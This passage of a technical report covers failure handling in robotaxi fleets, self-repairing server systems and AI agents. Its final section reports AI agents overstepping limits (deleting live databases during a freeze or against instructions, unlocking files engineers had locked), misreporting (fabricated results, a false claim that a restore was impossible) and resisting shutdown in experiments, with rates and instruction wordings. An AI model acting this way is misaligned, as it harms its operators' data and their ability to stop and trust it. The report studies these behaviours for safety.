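cars stopped = 1,000 − 400 = 600

time each car is stopped = 600 / 40 = 15 minutes

Each car gets help for only 30 seconds of those 15 minutes and waits for the rest. Nearly 400 cars are stopped after the first ten minutes. In general, if N cars each drive for T minutes between requests and the helpers answer c requests a minute, each stop lasts N/c − T minutes as long as the helpers are fully occupied.

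| Change to the fleet | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Cars ask every 20 minutes | 800 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 40 helpers | 800 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Operator withdraws 500 cars | 400 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| Each request takes a minute | 200 | 800 | 40 minutes |
| Link to the helpers fails | 0 | 1,000 | Until the link returns |

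Requests could easily take a minute if the helpers have to find a way past other stopped robotaxis, and that delay would leave more cars stopped and waiting for help. The calculation leaves out this effect and assumes that stopped cars do not block moving ones, so a real jam could be more severe.

The row for withdrawn cars is the most useful to an operator. Withdrawing 500 cars leaves as many moving as before, because those 500 were only adding to the queue.

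### Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had reportedly stopped. Some were in the main lanes of an expressway, where other vehicles rear-ended them, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Police said nobody was injured. Fortune China (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

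One passenger pressed the SOS button, got through in seconds, was told there was a network fault and got out through the door, according to FintecDaily (2026). Another told reporters that the system kept cutting off his emergency calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (ifeng, August 2026).

Police attributed the stoppage to a system malfunction, and this preliminary finding is still the only official one on the cause. Cheng (2026), in *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*, reported that the exact cause was under investigation. A city transport official promised in April that the results would be made public. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily found that it was still undisclosed in September.

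According to a July 2026 ifeng article, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. This fits what the passenger heard about a network fault, but the article cites no source. Nobody has established that maintenance or a software update was involved, so the case is evidence about cars in a degraded state, not about servicing.

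Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Two weeks later, three ministries ordered nationwide self-inspections, according to CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). By the end of the month, China had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. A later Bloomberg report, carried by The Star, says that the industry review ended in late June and that some cities then resumed issuing permits.

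Wuhan has been slower to recover. In August, residents reported hailing cars in outer districts, though some in one district waited a long time without getting one. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that local officials were still describing road tests in one development zone to prepare for a phased commercial restart.

China also has a new mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It sets out when and how a car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). ifeng reported that the June draft required the car's own system to act sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. If a lost link did stop the cars in Wuhan, that requirement addresses the problem directly.

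In August, Apollo Go changed its terms to list network faults, lost communication and power failures as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. Other road users, such as a driver who runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi, have not agreed to those terms.

### The case for stopping

There are still good reasons for a car to stop where it is. At 50 km/h it covers 14 metres every second, so if it has lost its forward sensors and keeps driving towards a better place, it could hit something it can't detect. Stopping also requires fewer working parts than any alternative. Most faults affect one car at a time, and on slow city streets a single car standing in a lane is unlikely to hurt anyone. Even in Wuhan, police reported no injuries. In the Cruise crash, the woman would not have been dragged if the car had stayed where it was.

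These arguments are strongest when the car's own sensing, steering or braking is in doubt, or when it has just hit something. They are much weaker when only the link has failed, because the car can still detect the road and drive to the kerb. The car should therefore respond according to what went wrong instead of stopping for every fault. After contact with a person, it should stay where it is until someone has checked, even if the link is down and it has to wait for a responder. If it loses its link on an expressway, it should keep going to the nearest place out of the traffic.

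### Preventing a mass stop

The most direct way to shorten the queue is to let cars proceed without confirmation more often, and Waymo chose it. After the blackout, it began sending its fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark signals more decisively. However, remote helpers can no longer catch mistakes at crossings they don't check. If one unconfirmed crossing in 10,000 led to a collision, a rate invented for illustration, 7,000 crossings would have about a 50% chance of causing at least one. An operator would need to know the real rate before dropping the check.

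More remote helpers would also shorten the queue, but they would raise staffing costs. Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration vehicles require one remote safety officer per car by default, or at least one per three cars with special approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). At one per three, the invented fleet would have 334 helpers instead of 20 and hardly any queue, but it would still have the same problem if the link failed.

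An operator can also limit how many cars stop in the road at once. When 50 are waiting, the fleet software could stop sending cars into the blackout area and direct those nearby to park. The invented fleet would reach this limit within a minute. The limit can only restrict where healthy cars go, and must never keep a car with failing brakes driving. Because fleet software cannot reach cars that have lost their link, each car also needs a stopping place chosen beforehand. Neighbouring cars need different ones, or 100 cars may head for the same ten spaces.

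Withdrawing a fleet works best in stages. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. If the hypothetical fleet sent all 1,000 cars back at once and the depot gate could admit five a minute, the last car would wait over three hours, probably in a queue on a public road.

### Recovering a stopped car from the roadside

Shanghai's rules give operators 15 minutes to send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle. That is realistic for one car, but if 100 stop at once and ten crews each need 12 minutes per car, the crews will take two hours to move them all.

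Police officers and firefighters often arrive first, so it would help if they could move a car without waiting for the company. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. Smith points out that cities in effect subsidise the industry by doing this work. The work can also be dangerous. If a stopped robotaxi is only waiting for its link to return, it could resume its trip while a firefighter is attaching a tow strap, much as the driverless forklift in Washington State resumed its task when a worker removed the plastic.

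A service state, the roadside version of a maintenance mode, would prevent this. A recovery using it could follow the sequence below, which is a suggestion and does not come from a standard.

1. **Shield the car.** The crew parks a vehicle with warning lights behind it, leaving a gap, and stays out of the car's path.
2. **Select the service state.** A remote worker or a control on the outside of the car disables its motors and automatic steering and applies the parking brake. A light confirms the change. From then on, the car ignores remote driving commands, and nothing its sensors detect can make it move.
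3. **Look underneath.** The crew checks for people and debris before moving the car in any direction.
4. **Let the passengers out**, on the side away from traffic, once there is a safe place for them to stand. If there is a fire or another immediate danger, this comes first.
5. **Move the car.** A tow truck lifts it, or a trained responder drives it at walking pace with a control that stops the car when released.
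6. **End the service state at the depot.** A technician clears the old route and any stored commands, checks the sensors, and restarts the car from outside its path.

The parking brake needs a separate release. A car in neutral on a 5% slope accelerates at about 0.4 m/s² after allowing for rolling resistance, so it reaches 2 m/s in five seconds. A responder who has released the brake to push the car may not be able to hold it.

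A prankster or thief could use the outside control to strand a car in traffic. Requiring a code would deter them but would also delay a police officer who does not have it. One compromise is to let anyone use the control when the car is stationary, alert the operator each time, and require authorisation only to release the brake or end the service state.

When a failed link comes back, hundreds of cars may be ready to move at once, some with crews still beside them. The operator should restart the cars in small groups, beginning with those blocking others. Any car in the service state should stay where it is until its crew reports that everyone is clear.

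## Planned work on computer systems that repair themselves

Large websites run on thousands of servers, and software automatically replaces or bypasses those that fail. A technician who unplugs a network cable can set off that software, much as the foreman in Michigan set off a robot arm by handling a sensor connector. The harm is usually lost service or inconsistent data, not injury. But it can spread far beyond the equipment under repair because many machines respond to the same signal in the same way, as in a robotaxi fleet that loses its network.

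### Health checks, failover and self-isolation

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers. A busy site has many servers, and a program called a load balancer divides the requests among them. The load balancer sends each server a small test message, called a health check, every few seconds to find out whether it is working. If a server fails to answer several in a row, the load balancer stops sending it requests.

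Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, distinguishes liveness, local and dependency health checks in *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*. A liveness check tests whether a server responds, a local check tests whether its own software and disk work, and a dependency check tests whether it can reach other systems it needs, such as a database. Dependency checks find more faults, but if a shared database goes down, every server that depends on it fails the check at once, even though none of the servers is broken.

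Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a component judged faulty to a backup. In many databases, one copy of the data (the primary) accepts all changes, and the other copies (replicas) receive them a moment later. If the primary stops responding, failover turns a replica into the new primary. Any changes the old primary had accepted but not yet passed on are then missing from the new one.

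Some systems also isolate themselves. A site that fails its own tests stops announcing that it is available, and users reach another site instead.

Each of these reflexes relies on indirect evidence. A server that someone has switched off stops responding, just as a burnt-out one does. Planned work can also overload healthy equipment until it fails its checks. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* describes an example from 29 September 2026, when a planned update in Sweden emptied an internal service's caches (stores of recently used data). Requests the caches would normally have handled went to a second service, whose traffic rose to about 20 times its usual level. Its servers ran out of network connections and could not reach their database, so they failed their health checks and restarted automatically. The restarts left fewer servers to handle the load, and more of them failed.

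The database was healthy. Engineers added servers and memory without much success. About six hours after the update began, they changed the health check so that it no longer depended on a remote connection, and service recovered within 18 minutes. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends restarting a program only if it doesn't respond at all, and using a separate check of whether it can currently handle requests to decide whether to send it any.

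### GitHub, October 2018

GitHub hosts software projects. On 21 October 2018, routine replacement of failing optical equipment cut the link between its East Coast network hub and its main data centre for 43 seconds, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

That was long enough for Orchestrator, the program that managed database failover, to act. Orchestrator ran in several places, and a majority of its copies had to agree before it acted, so that one isolated copy could not take over by mistake. The copies on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast could still reach each other, so they formed a majority and made West Coast databases the new primaries. The vote did not prevent this failover because the main data centre really was unreachable.

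When the link returned, GitHub's applications immediately began writing to the West Coast databases. The East Coast databases still held a few seconds of changes that had never been copied, including 954 in one of the busiest clusters. Each coast now had data that the other lacked, so engineers could not switch back without risking the loss of some of it. By the time they were planning the recovery, the West Coast databases had taken in nearly 40 minutes of new data.

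They chose to keep the new data and rebuild the East Coast databases, partly from backups. The applications were still running on the East Coast, so each database call had to cross the country, and many users found the site unusable. If a page makes 20 calls in a row and each round trip takes 60 milliseconds (both invented figures), the network alone adds 1.2 seconds.

Service stayed degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break in the link. GitHub reported that it ultimately lost no user data, although it was still reconciling some changes by hand. But it dropped about 200,000 webhook messages, which notify other companies' software of changes, because they had expired while waiting in a paused queue. An expiry time is a sensible protection for a robot arm's movement commands, but here it caused GitHub to discard messages that people still wanted.

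A one-minute delay before failover would have prevented the incident, but it would also have added a minute to the outage whenever a primary really failed. GitHub instead decided to stop Orchestrator from promoting databases in another region. Orchestrator had followed its configuration, but the applications could not handle the result. Under the new rule, however, the destruction of the whole East Coast site would leave the database down until a person acted.

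### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's data centres are connected by a private network called the backbone, and engineers often take part of it offline for repairs. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) explains that during one such job, someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity, but it disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The company declined to give Communications of the ACM any further details.

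A second failure followed at the smaller sites that link Facebook to the internet. These sites run name servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. Other networks find the name servers through routes that Facebook advertises using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). If a name server cannot reach the data centres, it withdraws its routes. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week* points out that this helps when a few sites are offline, because users are sent to the next nearest one. This time every site lost its connection and withdrew its routes, so nobody could reach the name servers even though they were still running.

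Facebook would have been down even with the routes up, because its data centres were cut off. But losing the name servers also broke many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate. The out-of-band network, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main one fails, was down too. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

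After restoring the backbone, Facebook increased the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook drew on its experience from drills in which it takes whole regions offline.

A name server that loses contact with the data centres cannot easily determine whether only its own connection has failed or every name server's has. One remedy is to choose in advance a few sites that never withdraw automatically. AWS load balancers use a similar idea. According to *Health checks for your target groups*, if every server behind a load balancer is unhealthy, the load balancer sends requests to all of them, because having no servers is no better.

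### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 began with a software defect, not planned work, but the recovery returned equipment to service in much the same way as maintenance does. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One copy, running slowly, wrote an old list over a newer one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to intervene.

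They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but a long backlog had built up in the systems that start and connect new servers. From 5:30 a.m., the health-check system brought new servers into service before they had received all their network settings. Some checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. Later checks would succeed, so working equipment kept going out of service and coming back.

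The changing results overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover away from whole availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, and left some applications without enough capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover. The healthy equipment returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. Engineers switched failover back on at 2:09 p.m., after the supply of new servers had recovered. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover of this kind.

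### A maintenance mode for servers

Below is a suggested sequence of what a maintenance mode for self-repairing systems has to include, based on the three incidents and supported where possible by existing practice.

1. Announce the work in a record that the automation reads before it acts. The record lists the equipment, the start and end times, the person responsible and everything that depends on the equipment. At GitHub, the work was on optical equipment but the reflex that fired belonged to the databases. The record should bind anything that can restart or replace a server, including AI agents that operate infrastructure.

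2. Move the load away before touching the equipment. The load balancer stops sending a server new requests and lets it finish the old ones. For a database, an engineer lets the replica catch up and then makes it the primary deliberately, so that no changes are stranded.

3. Suspend only the responses that the work would trigger, only on the affected equipment and only for a set time. Ceph, a program that stores several copies of data across many disks, has a flag called "noout" for this. Without it, Ceph treats a disk that stays silent as lost and starts rebuilding its data elsewhere. Ceph's *Troubleshooting OSDs* says that in newer versions it is safer to set the flag on the affected disks or host than on the whole cluster.

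4. Cap the total capacity that maintenance and automation together may take out of service.

5. Keep a way in for repair staff that does not depend on the system under repair. Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, describe an incident at Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which a faulty update made a scheduler stop running programs, including one the scheduler itself needed. Engineers could not undo the update in the normal way because that required the scheduler. They used a tool that starts programs without it, and they now practise with that tool in mandatory drills. Because Meta releases changes in stages, only one data centre was affected, and most users had only a short outage while engineers redirected traffic.

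6. Re-enable the responses in steps. The repaired server first has to show that it can do real work, with its configuration loaded and its network connected. It then takes a small share of the traffic while its caches fill, and the next server follows only if the first stays healthy.

Skipping the readiness check in the last step can also disable the backup. Microsoft Azure reports that on 30 September 2026, some network gateways restarted for an update and were marked healthy before they had recovered their routing information. The update then moved to the second gateway in each pair, and some customers lost their connection because neither gateway had its routes. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways loaded the last configuration known to work. This reflex would have helped more if it had started sooner.

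### How much capacity automation may remove

Suppose that ten servers share 900 requests a second, and that each can handle 120. Every server that leaves raises the load on the rest:

| Servers taking requests | Requests per second for each | Within the limit of 120? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | Yes |
| 9 | 100 | Yes |
| 8 | 112.5 | Yes |
| 7 | 129 | No |
| 6 | 150 | No |

An engineer takes one server out for repair, and then a faulty health check fails two healthy ones. Without a cap, the load balancer removes both. The remaining seven are overloaded and begin to miss their own checks, and each removal makes the next more likely until none are left. The cap that prevents this is:

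servers needed = 900 / 120 = 7.5, rounded up to 8

servers that may be out = 10 − 8 = 2

The server under repair counts toward this limit of two, so the automation may remove only one more. It leaves the other suspect server in service and alerts an engineer. That server is actually healthy, so no requests are lost.

If the suspect server is dead, an eighth of all requests go to it and fail. If users' apps retry each failed request once, the load on each server rises to 127 requests a second, which is over the limit. A cap therefore needs some margin, and the servers need to be able to reject excess requests using few resources, as Google recommends. Once the engineer has confirmed the fault and removed the dead server, the other seven can handle 840 requests a second and reject the remaining 60, or about 7%.

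The right cap also changes with traffic. At 400 requests a second, four servers are enough and six may be out. At 1,080, the site needs nine, so only the server under repair may be out. This is a good reason to do the work when traffic is low. Microsoft's update in Sweden coincided with peak hours.

Existing systems use simpler, fixed caps. Ceph stops marking disks as lost when the share still in use falls to a minimum, which is 75% by default according to Red Hat's *Appendix G. Ceph Monitor and OSD configuration options*. When many servers in a zone look unhealthy, Kubernetes moves work off them more slowly, and in clusters of up to 50 servers it stops moving work off them altogether, as Huawei Cloud's *Large Cluster Threshold* explains. A fixed threshold is easy to check but may be too loose at peak hours.

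A cap has to act early, because a collapse is hard to reverse. If all ten servers have crashed, the first to restart receives all 900 requests, 7.5 times its limit, and crashes again. Engineers have to hold back most of the traffic until the other servers are running. Google suggests letting through as little as 1% at first.

### When suspended protection misses a real fault

In January 2023, a command issued during router work in Madrid disrupted Microsoft's worldwide network. According to Microsoft's review, reposted in LeanIX's *Service Disruption in all regions*, the systems that remove unhealthy devices and optimise traffic were paused during the event. The routers had recovered by 09:25 UTC, but some customers kept losing data packets until engineers restarted those systems by hand. The network did not fully recover until 12:43.

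How dangerous a suspension is depends mostly on how long it lasts and how much it covers. Suppose that a Ceph cluster has 100 disks, each with a 2% chance of failing in a year, and someone sets "noout" on the whole cluster:

expected failures in 2 hours = 100 × 0.02 × 2 / 8,760 ≈ 0.0005

expected failures in 30 days = 100 × 0.02 × 30 / 365 ≈ 0.16

During a two-hour job, the chance that another disk fails is about 1 in 2,000. If the engineer forgets to remove the flag for a month, the chance rises to about 15%, and Ceph will not automatically rebuild the missing copies. Setting the flag on only one host avoids most of this risk, because Ceph still responds to failures elsewhere.

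Some protections suspend themselves after they act. Robert (2021), in *Orchestrator stuck trying to failover mariadb*, asked for help with an Orchestrator installation that would not fail over. According to the error message, the cluster had recently had a failover and would not get another unless someone acknowledged the first, but Robert could find no sign of an earlier attempt. Blocking repeated failovers keeps a database from switching back and forth, but it can also prevent a needed failover when the next fault is real.

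A time limit prevents a forgotten suspension from lasting for months, but its expiry can also cause trouble. The Azure gateway incident began when a temporary ban on updates expired and many postponed updates started within a short period. They overloaded a service that an earlier change had already slowed down. Ceph's documentation warns that once someone clears a flag such as "noout", the action it blocked can be expected to start soon after. If the repaired server is still off, Ceph may start copying its data just as the engineer is about to switch it on.

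The system should warn the engineer before a suspension of automatic responses expires, and let the engineer extend it by giving a reason. If nobody answers, the system can resume monitoring and easily reversed responses on its own, at a limited rate. A response that is hard to undo, such as promoting a database on the other side of the country, should wait for a person even after the suspension expires.

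## Updating, pausing and shutting down AI agents

An AI agent that manages servers may be able to delete a database as easily as restart one, so engineers need a way to stop it while they work. Like GitHub's failover software, an agent responds to faults on its own. Engineers could read that software's configuration beforehand, but an agent's model chooses a response when the fault occurs, so nobody can list every possible response before the work starts.

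### What maintenance means for an agent

An agent consists of an AI model, a program that carries out the actions the model requests, tools such as a database connection, and the credentials (passwords and access tokens) that the tools use. Maintenance can affect any of these.

| Job | What changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model | A new model gets the same tools and instructions | It may respond differently to the same wording, or misread unfinished work |
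| Remove a tool | One module goes offline | The agent may find an unsafe way to do without it |
| Freeze changes | The agent may read data but not alter it | The freeze may be only a sentence in its instructions |
| Pause the agent | Work stops and continues later | Data may be half changed, or out of date when work resumes |
| End the agent | Work stops for good | A supervising program may restart it, or its credentials may still work |

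### When a tool stops working

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and made a chosen tool fail partway through. In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents gave the right answer 19–68% of the time, depending on the model. In 6–26% of runs they presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

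The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agent fabricated an answer in 38% of runs. In one, it received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the actual $48,750. When the system refused access to a file, 15% of runs ended in fabrication and 78% in an honest failure.

Kaynar and colleagues then varied only what the failed tool returned. Fabrication occurred in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 20% when it returned an empty result and 16% when it returned an explicit refusal. An engineer who takes a tool offline should therefore make it return an explicit refusal rather than leave it partly working.

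A refusal can also prompt an agent to remove the obstacle. In another variation, the agents could change the permissions on a locked file. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 10% to 82%. The test counts this as recovery, but if an engineer had locked the file for maintenance, unlocking it would undo the engineer's work.

A tool that becomes unavailable may itself be a safeguard. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested seven models on tasks that required a protective step first, such as backing up a file before editing it. When they made the protective service fail, the agent went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. The same happened in another nine runs with randomly placed faults. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed its task, so anyone checking only the result would have missed the lack of protection.

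Agents also skipped the protection in 84 of 251 runs with no fault, so tool failure was not the only cause. Five of the seven models belong to series first released in 2024 or 2025, so newer models may do better. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 2026, also lost protection more often when the service failed.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case where Gemini 3 Flash made up a result without calling any tool. Given the same task, Claude Opus 4.7 listed the missing tool and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. Such cases show that some models can handle a missing tool well, but they don't show how reliably those models do so.

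### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. During a declared "code and action freeze", the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database. He also acknowledged complaints about the code freeze. The freeze is known mainly from Lemkin's posts, and it evidently left the agent able to write to the database.

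The explanation for the deletion comes from the agent, which wrote that it had run commands without permission and panicked when database queries came back empty. In one message quoted by Tom's Hardware, it said it "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce such an explanation without any reliable record of what led to its earlier action. Logs could confirm whether the queries returned no results, but not that the agent panicked.

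The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. LatestLY reproduces his later post saying that the rollback had worked. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. During maintenance, engineers should inspect the system directly to determine its state and verify the agent's account against what they find.

Masad said Replit was separating development databases from production ones and working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. The separation would have helped most, because an agent without access to the production database cannot delete it, however it interprets an empty query. NDTV reports that he also promised a refund and an investigation.

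### PocketOS, April 2026

A similar deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in its test environment. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to resolve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, a cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

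An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Jeremy Crane, who runs PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* lists his reasons: one unconfirmed request could erase a volume and its backups, and access tokens meant for one environment worked in others.

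Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before deleting data. This delay gives people time to notice a mistake, even if the agent has ignored its instructions.

### Experiments with shutdown

Agents may also keep working after someone tries to stop them. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model solved simple maths problems in an isolated test environment, then received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The researchers recorded whether the model allowed the shutdown or interfered so that it could finish. They use "resistance" to describe this interference, without implying a wish to survive.

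When given no instruction about shutdown, 8 of the 13 models interfered with it at least once in 1,000 trials, according to ScienceAlert. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed shutdown unless told not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5.

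Grok 4 was much more sensitive to how and where the instruction appeared:

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Trials with resistance |
|---|---|
| None about shutdown | 93% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Shutdown has priority over every other instruction | 2% |
| Allow shutdown, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which normally have more authority than a user's message. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised that models obeyed an instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

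Models may resist shutdown because they are trying to complete the task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the instructions were ambiguous because the model had orders both to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so. According to Thorstad, the team eliminated resistance in three models by clarifying the instructions and explaining how to comply. It also found no resistance when it told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive.

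BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, published a one-week project that repeated the test on o4-mini with each side's wording. The original wording produced resistance in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23% in the original study. DeepMind's wording produced none in another 100 runs. With so few runs, the true rate under DeepMind's wording could still be as high as about 3%, and the project tested only one model.

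The two explanations overlap, because the ambiguity matters only if the model gives weight to finishing its task. Clearer priorities reduce resistance, even in Grok 4. But ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the 67%, since that instruction covered unfinished work. Thorstad adds that the problem is largely limited to one model, and that the experiment used a single task in which continuing would do no significant harm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown to cause a catastrophe.

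In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

### Stop requests to newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting stop requests into recordings of agents at work. Each model could check whether a request carried a trusted operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of cases on every set.

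The researchers also ran versions without signatures and versions with a false stop request hidden in a file or query result. The table shows results for the set with the most failures.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
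| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without signatures, an outsider can easily stop a model that obeys every request, and one that distrusts requests may ignore its operator. Fable 5's 23% may therefore partly reflect sensible caution. Even with signatures, some models kept working after confirming that a request was genuine. In one response, Kimi K3 treated a warning that it was running out of budget as a reason to finish quickly, even though the warning included an order to stop.

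In the runs without signatures, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the agent continued without stopping or refusing. Monitoring software that searches only for refusals would miss these failures.

These rates are much lower than Grok 4's, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Biyani and colleagues measured the response to a single request and did not test whether a model would interfere with a shutdown mechanism. Other AI models also judged most of the transcripts to be likely tests, so the agents may have behaved differently than they would in real use.

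### Why an agent might avoid interruption

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding successful actions. Suppose that an agent expects a total reward R if nobody interrupts it. The chance of interruption is p, an interruption would cost it L in lost reward, and preventing the interruption would cost c:

expected reward if it allows interruption = R − pL

expected reward if it prevents interruption = R − c

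An agent that maximises expected reward gains from preventing an interruption if pL > c, where p is the probability of the interruption, L is the reward the agent would lose, and c is the reward it gives up to prevent it. With p = 0.2, L = 50 and c = 3, the agent gives up 3 to avoid an expected loss of 10. It can have this incentive without a survival instinct, because it cannot collect the reward while switched off.

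If saving the agent's progress means that an interruption loses only the last step, worth 5, then pL is 1 and the agent no longer gains by preventing the interruption. Permissions that restrict the agent's access to the off switch raise c, ideally until prevention is impossible.

Thorstad objects that such arguments leave out what a stop request can tell the agent. The request is evidence that continuing may do harm. Suppose it leads the agent to estimate a 20% chance of harm worth −500:

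value of continuing = 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 500 = −60

Stopping is now better for the agent if its reward counts harm to people and it takes the request seriously. The original argument therefore depends on assumptions about what the agent values. Today's language-model agents may not make this calculation, but training could still reinforce behaviour that fits it.

### What safe interruptibility solves

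Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), study how to keep a learning agent from changing its behaviour because people interrupt it. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, the average reward for fetching boxes falls from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it fetched boxes.

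Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions, not as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it still learns to act as though no further interruptions will occur. The definition limits how often interruptions succeed early in training so that the agent can explore, but the limit can rise towards 100% as training continues.

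Whether an agent meets the definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow. Sarsa, another method, uses the action that actually follows, even if a person forced it:

Q-learning estimate = r + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa estimate = r + γ × value of the next action taken

Suppose that an action earns no immediate reward, later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9, the best next action is worth 10 and a forced stop is worth 0. Q-learning estimates the action's value at 9 whether or not someone interrupts the agent. Sarsa's estimate averages 4.5 if interruptions happen half the time, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible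 too.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible by default. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies how to make agents safely interruptible when several learn together.

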